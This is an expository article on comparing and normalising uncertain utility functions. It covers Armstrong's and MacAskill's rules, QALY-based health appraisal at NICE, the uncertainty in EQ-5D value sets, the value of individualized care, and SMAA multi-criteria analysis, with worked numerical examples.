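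In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports joint work with the same three philosophers, Armstrong (2018) sees more advantages in equal range. Adding an exact copy of an existing option never changes the weights under equal range, but can change them under every other rule that Armstrong compares. Equal variance also responds to information that is irrelevant under every function. Suppose the first function's utilities depend only on what the person does on sunny days, and the second's only on what they do on rainy days. On rainy days, the person will also see a car, equally likely to be red or blue, so they can make extra plans that depend on its colour. If all plans count equally, these extra plans halve the second function's variance, so equal variance raises its weight by 41%. The best and worst plans keep the same utilities, so equal range leaves the weights unchanged. In the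 table of formal properties in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, equal range meets all four of the conditions on which the rules differ, and equal variance fails two.

Under either rule, options that nobody would take can change which option is chosen. In the five-option case, D and E are worthless under both functions, but removing them changes the choice under equal variance from A to B. The choice under equal range remains B, but adding an option worth 0 under the first function and −10 under the second doubles the second function's range and changes the choice to A. Armstrong is uneasy about this influence of the worst option. The result can also depend on whether the analyst equalises over outcomes or over acts, which Armstrong discusses in *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities*. For the patient, equalising the gap between full health and death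 favours surgery, while equalising the gap between the two available acts produces a tie.

Applying a rule afresh to each decision causes a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every such rule can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. When there are only two options, equalising any measure of spread makes the difference between them the same size under every function, so the rule recommends whichever option is more likely to be better. If three equally likely functions rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. MacAskill and colleagues therefore equalise over all the decisions that a person might face, weighted by how likely each is. This avoids the cycle, but it makes advice about an operation depend on a list of other decisions that nobody can write down with confidence.

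Later proposals also have problems. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) scales each function by how much its best option gains over a lottery in which a randomly selected function decides. This removes the need to count options, but Armstrong notes that it tends to count probabilities twice. If there are two options and the function that favours the first has a 60% probability, that function should count 1.5 times as much as the other, but under this rule it counts 2.25 times as much. A comment on Armstrong's earlier post suggests giving an extra dollar the same value under every function. For the client who was either indifferent to risk or had a risk aversion coefficient of 0.08, the result depends on how much money the person receiving that dollar already has. The 80% chance of $100 is better than $50 for certain if the person has nothing, but the sure $50 is better if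 the person has more than about $32.

Giving each utility function equal weight is an attractive aim when the functions belong to different people, because each person may have a claim to fair treatment. That reason does not apply to one patient who is unsure of their own tastes. If death would be five times as bad under one possible set of tastes as under another, equal weights would misrepresent the stakes. When the patient has no view on how the stakes compare, a formula can still serve as a starting point. The doctor can then ask whether the stakes could plausibly differ by enough to reverse the advice, which in this case takes a ratio of 1.67.

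## How much utility uncertainty changes decisions in health and public policy

Health services set the utility scale by convention, counting a year in full health as 1 for everyone and death as 0. Analysts measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). For example, four years in a state with a utility of 0.7 make 2.8 QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. In its 2026 manual, NICE asks for results at two values of a QALY, £25,000 and £35,000.

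### Simulating the decision

Every utility in these analyses is an estimate. Analysts allow for this with probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw one value from every distribution, run the model with those values, and repeat the process thousands of times. If a QALY is worth $\lambda$, each run gives treatment $j$ a net benefit of

$$NB_j=\lambda Q_j-C_j$$

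where $Q_j$ is the number of QALYs and $C_j$ is the cost. Analysts average the net benefits over all the runs. They also report the share of runs in which a treatment has the highest net benefit, which is its probability of being cost-effective.

For utilities, they often choose a beta distribution, because its values always lie between 0 and 1. If the estimated mean is $m$ and its standard error is $s$, the two parameters of the distribution are

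$$\alpha=mk,\qquad \beta=(1-m)k,\qquad k=\frac{m(1-m)}{s^2}-1$$

A Thai study of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, *Cost-utility analysis of biologic disease-modifying antirheumatic drugs*, shows the usual practice. The researchers took their utilities from interviews with 464 patients and drew values from beta distributions in 5,000 simulations. A beta distribution only covers values from 0 to 1, so it doesn't suit the worst health states, which some people consider worse than death and give negative utilities.

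The treatment with the highest average net benefit is not always the one that does best in the most simulation runs. Suppose a new drug has a net benefit of £4,000 per patient in 40% of runs and a net loss of £1,000 in the other 60%, compared with current treatment. It is probably not cost-effective, but its net benefit averages £1,000, so a health service that has to decide now should fund it. The 60% is still useful because it is the probability that the health service would decide differently if it knew the truth. NICE asks for both the average net benefit and the probability that a treatment is cost-effective.

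Simulating many possible values of the utilities often leads to the same decision as a single calculation with their means. If a model only multiplies utilities by years and adds up the results, uncertainty about the utilities doesn't change the expected total, as long as it is independent of the other uncertainties. NICE therefore prefers a probabilistic estimate unless the model is linear. If longer survival tends to go with higher utility, multiplying average survival by average utility understates the benefit.

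### Uncertain averages and patients who differ

NICE wants the distributions in a simulation to describe uncertainty about averages. Differences between patients call for a different decision. Suppose 100 patients value H at 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error of that average is 0.02. The table uses one beta distribution for the differences between patients and another for the uncertainty about the average, and again compares living with H to an operation worth 0.75.

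| | Uncertainty about the average | Differences between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the utility of H is above 0.75 | Under 1% | 47% |
| Value of perfect information, per patient | Under 0.0001 | 0.057 |

If every patient must have the same treatment, the health service can be almost certain that surgery is the better policy, and interviewing more patients to improve the average would waste money. But nearly half of the patients would do better to live with H, so asking each of them about their preferences before treatment could be well worthwhile. An analyst who mistakenly simulates the wider distribution across individual patients will conclude that surgery is only slightly more likely than not to be the better policy.

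NICE leaves this second kind of spread out of its funding decisions. Patients describe their own health, but a representative sample of the public supplies the utilities. NICE also does not accept subgroups that differ only in their individual utilities or preferences. Patients can still decline a treatment that NICE recommends, but an unusually strong preference for a treatment will not get it funded if it isn't worth its cost on average.

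*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) proposes summarising people's differing utilities with a quantile, such as the median or the lower quartile, instead of the mean. A lower quantile gives more priority to the people who fare worst. Suppose five people value one health state at 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and −0.4, and all value another at 0.6. The first state has the higher median (0.8, against 0.6), but the second has the higher mean (0.6, against 0.4).

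Manski and Mullahy used a survey in which 1,200 people in the United Kingdom each valued ten health states out of a set of 102. The ranking of some states depended on whether they were ranked by the mean, the median or one of the quartiles of people's valuations. One of the states whose rank changed most was being unable to walk about or to wash and dress, with moderate problems with everyday activities, pain and mood.

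Quantiles require weaker assumptions about the utility scale than means do. Manski and Mullahy need to know only how each person ranks a health state against various numbers of years in full health, not how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Quantiles also work better for states that people consider worse than death. The lowest value the UK interview could record was −1. If 20% of people give that answer but would have gone down to −2, the true mean is 0.2 lower than the recorded one, but the median is the same. Analysts who want the mean usually assume a normal distribution to fill in the missing values, so their estimate depends on a tail that nobody observed.

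However, a median does not reflect how much the minority has at stake. In the example with five people, the median would still be 0.8 if the last person valued the first state at −100. A doctor advising one patient, who thinks that patient is equally likely to resemble any of the five, should use the mean.

### The precision of published utilities

NICE prefers to take utilities for adults from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. The older version allows three answers to each of the five questions, which makes 243 health states. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states, fit a regression to the valuations, and use it to calculate a utility for every state. The list of utilities is called a value set.

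In the older UK value set, a person whose only problem is some anxiety or depression has a utility of 0.848, or 0.414 if the anxiety or depression is extreme. More than half of the difference comes from a deduction of 0.269 that applies whenever any of the five answers is the worst one, whether it concerns mood, pain or washing. If the public sees these problems differently, the formula will give some wrong utilities however many people the researchers interview.

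Estimates of precision depend heavily on whether the regression is assumed to have the right form. *Reporting uncertainty as standard errors around point estimates of values* (Devlin, Abangma and colleagues, 2023) makes that assumption and gives standard errors of 0.008 to 0.012 for the 243 UK utilities, so the 95% intervals are at most 0.05 wide. *Quantifying Parameter Uncertainty in EQ-5D-3L Value Sets* (Pullenayegum, Chan and Xie, 2016) drops the assumption for the US value set and reports a median width of 0.15. The form of the regression accounted for 84% of the prediction error. Researchers have reported that differences as small as 0.03 can matter to patients.

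Estimates of patients' mean utility look far too precise when they ignore uncertainty in the value set, the list that converts survey answers into utilities. *Underestimation of Variance of Predicted Health Utilities Derived from Multiattribute Utility Instruments* (2017) uses a survey of 3,958 sick adults whose mean utility was 0.827. The usual method gave a standard error of 0.003, but allowing for uncertainty in the value set raised it to 0.011. The value set therefore accounted for about 93% of the variance, as Pullenayegum and colleagues report, so surveying more patients would hardly improve the estimate.

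A decision between treatments depends on the difference in utility between them, so much of the error can cancel out. Suppose a treatment moves one patient in 20 from one health state to another, and each state's utility has a standard error of 0.038, equivalent to an interval 0.15 wide. If the two errors are independent, they add a standard error of only about 0.003 to the difference between the treated and untreated groups. In the International Subarachnoid Aneurysm Trial, which compared two treatments for burst aneurysms in the brain, allowing for sampling error in the UK value set raised the standard error of the difference in QALYs only from 0.01149 to 0.01155. This increase is a lower limit, because the calculation assumed that the regression had the correct form. Much less of the error would cancel out for a treatment that moved most patients to a different state.

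*Capturing Valuation Study Sampling Uncertainty in the Estimation of Health State Utility* (Poulimenos, Round and Baio, 2024) makes these errors easier to include. It gives each of the 243 UK utilities its own distribution, which allows for the model having the wrong form. Analysts can draw values directly from these distributions in a simulation.

### Whose values, and from when?

Standard errors don't cover the choice of value set. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses alongside multinational trials* applies different countries' value sets to the same patients in two trials. The choice of country changed the probability of cost-effectiveness by up to 8.3 percentage points in one trial and 11.1 in the other. When the researchers used a model to extend the second trial, the largest difference was 20.1 points. Shifts of this size could reverse only close decisions.

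On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new set of UK utilities for the version of the EQ-5D with five answers per question, as Lamb (2026) reports for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, had already rerun the models behind 39 earlier appraisal decisions with the new utilities, changing nothing else.

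| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatments | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that do not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

For 11 other treatments, which extend life in diseases other than cancer, the QALY gain rose in seven cases and fell in four.

The new value set gives most health states higher utilities, and raises the worst states most. Suppose a bad state goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and a better one from 0.8 to 0.85. An extra year of life in the bad state is then worth 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, but moving a patient from the bad state to the better one for a year gains only 0.25 QALYs instead of 0.3. Treatments that extend life therefore look better under the new values, and treatments that only relieve symptoms look worse.

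These changes are large enough to affect funding. The average increase would take a drug that doesn't extend life from £25,000 per QALY to about £40,000, well above NICE's upper threshold. Biz and colleagues had to remove confidential discounts from the prices, so it isn't possible to tell from their published ratios how many recommendations would have changed.

A simulation based on the old standard errors of about 0.01 would not have predicted this. Part of the difference between the two value sets may reflect changes in people's preferences since 1993, when the interviews for the older set took place. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the regression also changed, and a distribution around one value set treats all three as fixed.

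### What is it worth to ask each patient?

Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, put a figure on the benefit of treating patients according to their own preferences. They call it the expected value of individualized care. If $\theta$ stands for a patient's preferences and $NB_j(\theta)$ is the net benefit of treatment $j$ to a patient who has them, it is

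$$EVIC=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_j NB_j(\theta)\Big]-\max_j\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[NB_j(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the average benefit when each patient gets the treatment that is best for them. The second is the average benefit when all patients get the treatment that is best on average. The difference between them is the value of perfect information, except that the average is taken over patients instead of over one doctor's beliefs. In the clinic with 100 patients, the difference is 0.057 per patient.

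Basu and Meltzer applied the formula to 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. Treatment may help these men live longer, but it can cause side effects such as incontinence and impotence, and the men differ greatly in how much they mind these effects. They estimated that individualized care was worth about $70 million a year, compared with only $0.7 million for finding out which treatment was most cost-effective on average. In another decision model of prostate cancer, choosing by average preferences gave 30% of patients a treatment that was not the best for them.

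The value of tailoring treatment to each patient depends on who pays. Suppose a new treatment costs £7,000 more than the old one, a QALY is worth £30,000, and half of patients would gain 0.3 QALYs from the new treatment while the others would gain 0.1. The gains are worth £9,000 and £3,000. The average of £6,000 is less than the extra cost, so the best uniform policy is to keep the old treatment. Giving the new one only to the patients who would gain most adds £1,000 per patient, averaged over all patients. But if insurance covers the cost and patients choose for themselves, they will all pick the new treatment because they all gain something from it, and the result is an average loss of £1,000 per patient. For prostate cancer, Basu and Meltzer found that the value of individualized care almost disappeared when the people choosing ignored costs.

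Doctors can discover only some of the differences between patients by asking. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applies the measure to glaucoma, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, and examines which patient attributes contribute to it. A patient can say how much they would mind daily eye drops, but not how quickly their sight will deteriorate. An estimate that includes both kinds of attribute will overstate the benefit of interviewing patients.

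The $70 million is an upper limit for two other reasons. The estimate assumes that doctors learn each man's preferences without error, and a single noisy answer may be worth only half as much as perfect information. It also compares individualized care with giving every man the same treatment, although many doctors already discuss side effects with their patients. Basu and Meltzer say that future studies should take this into account.

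All of these estimates come from models that treat the recorded utilities as the truth. The test of questioning on women considering prenatal tests relied on the same assumption. A trial could randomly assign patients to a preference interview or to ordinary care. Researchers could then compare which treatments the two groups chose, and a year later ask how satisfied the patients were with the results. If the interview changed few choices, or changed them without making patients better off, the models would have overstated its value.

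### Choosing when nobody has stated the weights

Many public decisions involve several goals, and officials may be unable or unwilling to say how much weight each one deserves. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, turn the problem round. Their method, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, works out which weights would make each option the best. If option $i$ scores $x_{ic}$ on criterion $c$ and the criterion has weight $w_c$, the option's utility is

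$$u_i(w)=\sum_c w_c\,x_{ic}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. The acceptability index of the option is the share of all possible weights under which it ranks first:

$$a_i=\Pr\big(u_i(w)\ge u_k(w)\ \text{for every } k\big)$$

Analysts usually start with a uniform distribution, in which all combinations of weights are equally likely. If the scores are also uncertain, they draw them from separate distributions. The method also averages the weights that favour each option, to describe the kind of person who would choose it. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) developed the method further for group decisions in *SMAA-2*.

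Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model*, used stochastic multi-attribute acceptability analysis (SMAA) to compare plans for Helsinki's cargo harbour, alongside an environmental impact assessment. They could not use the decision-makers' own preferences, so they described the typical weights that would lead to choosing each plan. In medicine, IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* lists three drugs whose benefits and risks researchers have compared using the method: rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin.

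An invented example shows how to read the results. A city is choosing between three harbour plans based only on the environment and cost. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Plan | Environment | Cost | Ranks first if the environment's weight is | Acceptability index | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Above 0.6 | **40%** | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 20% | **0.6** |
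| C | 0 | 1 | Below 0.4 | **40%** | 0.5 |

Plan B has the lowest acceptability index but the highest average utility, because it rarely ranks first but is never bad. Like the probability of cost-effectiveness, the index measures how often an option ranks first and ignores by how much. An official who believes the uniform distribution describes their uncertainty about the right weights should choose B. The index is more useful to a council that will settle its priorities later and wants to know what it would have to believe to choose each plan. It does not predict a vote, since 40% of the possible weights could be held by 5% of the voters or by 90% of them.

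The main objection is that a uniform distribution is itself a strong assumption. Suppose the analyst divides "environment" into noise and water pollution and gives each plan its old environmental score on both. With uniformly distributed weights on three criteria, the environment's average weight rises from one half to two thirds. The index rises from 40% to 64% for plan A and falls from 40% to 16% for plan C. Plan A also becomes the plan with the highest average utility, even though neither the plans nor the city's values have changed.

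An option that nobody wants can have a similar effect. If the analyst goes back to two criteria and adds a fourth plan that costs twice as much as A and is as bad for the environment as C, the cost scale must stretch to include it. The cost scores of A, B and C become 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Plan A's index rises to 57%, although the new plan never ranks first. Equal weights now mean something different because the range of costs has doubled.

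Even a little information about priorities helps more than a neutral-looking distribution. If the council agrees that, on the original scales, the environment matters at least as much as cost, then plan C is ruled out and the indices of A and B become 80% and 20%. A survey of stakeholders could supply a distribution based on some evidence. The city may not need a distribution, though, because the council could just decide whether the environment's weight is below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.6, as in a simple sensitivity analysis.
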